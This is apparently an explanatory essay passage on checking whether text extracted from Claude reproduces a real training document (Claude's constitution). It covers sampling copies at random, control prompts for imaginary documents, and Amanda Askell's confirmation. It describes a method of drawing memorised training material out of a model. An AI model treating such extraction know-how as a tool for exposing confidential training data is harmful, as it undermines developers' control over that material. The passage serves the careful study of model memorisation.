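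The copies all had the same weights, so if a tester sets them to choose the most probable word every time, they will tend to agree on an invented text as readily as on a stored one. Agreement is much stronger evidence of a stored text when the copies pick words at random according to their probabilities. If each correct token has a probability of 0.99, a copy will reproduce a given 200-token passage about 13 percent of the time. At a probability of 0.6 per token, which would be high for free invention, it would almost never write the same 200 tokens twice.

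A good control would be to repeat the whole procedure with an equally plausible heading for a document that does not exist. If the copies agreed just as closely on the imaginary document, their agreement on the first would be no evidence that the model had stored it. Running the procedure on an earlier Claude model would be another useful check, though that model might have trained on a related document.

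At this stage the recovered text was a good lead. Within days, Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, confirmed that the text was based on a real document and that Anthropic had trained Claude on it. She added that the extracted versions were not always completely accurate but most were fairly faithful. An automatic ban on heavily prompted outputs would have discarded a largely correct finding.

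Askell's confirmation makes the text strong evidence that Claude had stored much of a real document. The text is weaker evidence for any particular sentence, because Askell did not say which passages were wrong. It is not evidence that Claude holds the values the text describes; showing that would require tests of Claude's behavior.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a full document of this kind, which it calls Claude's constitution. Comparing it with Weiss's text is useful but can't give an exact error rate, because Anthropic had kept revising the document. Where the two differ, the model may have reproduced the text incorrectly or Anthropic may have changed the wording. To tell which, someone would have to compare Weiss's text with the version Anthropic used in training.
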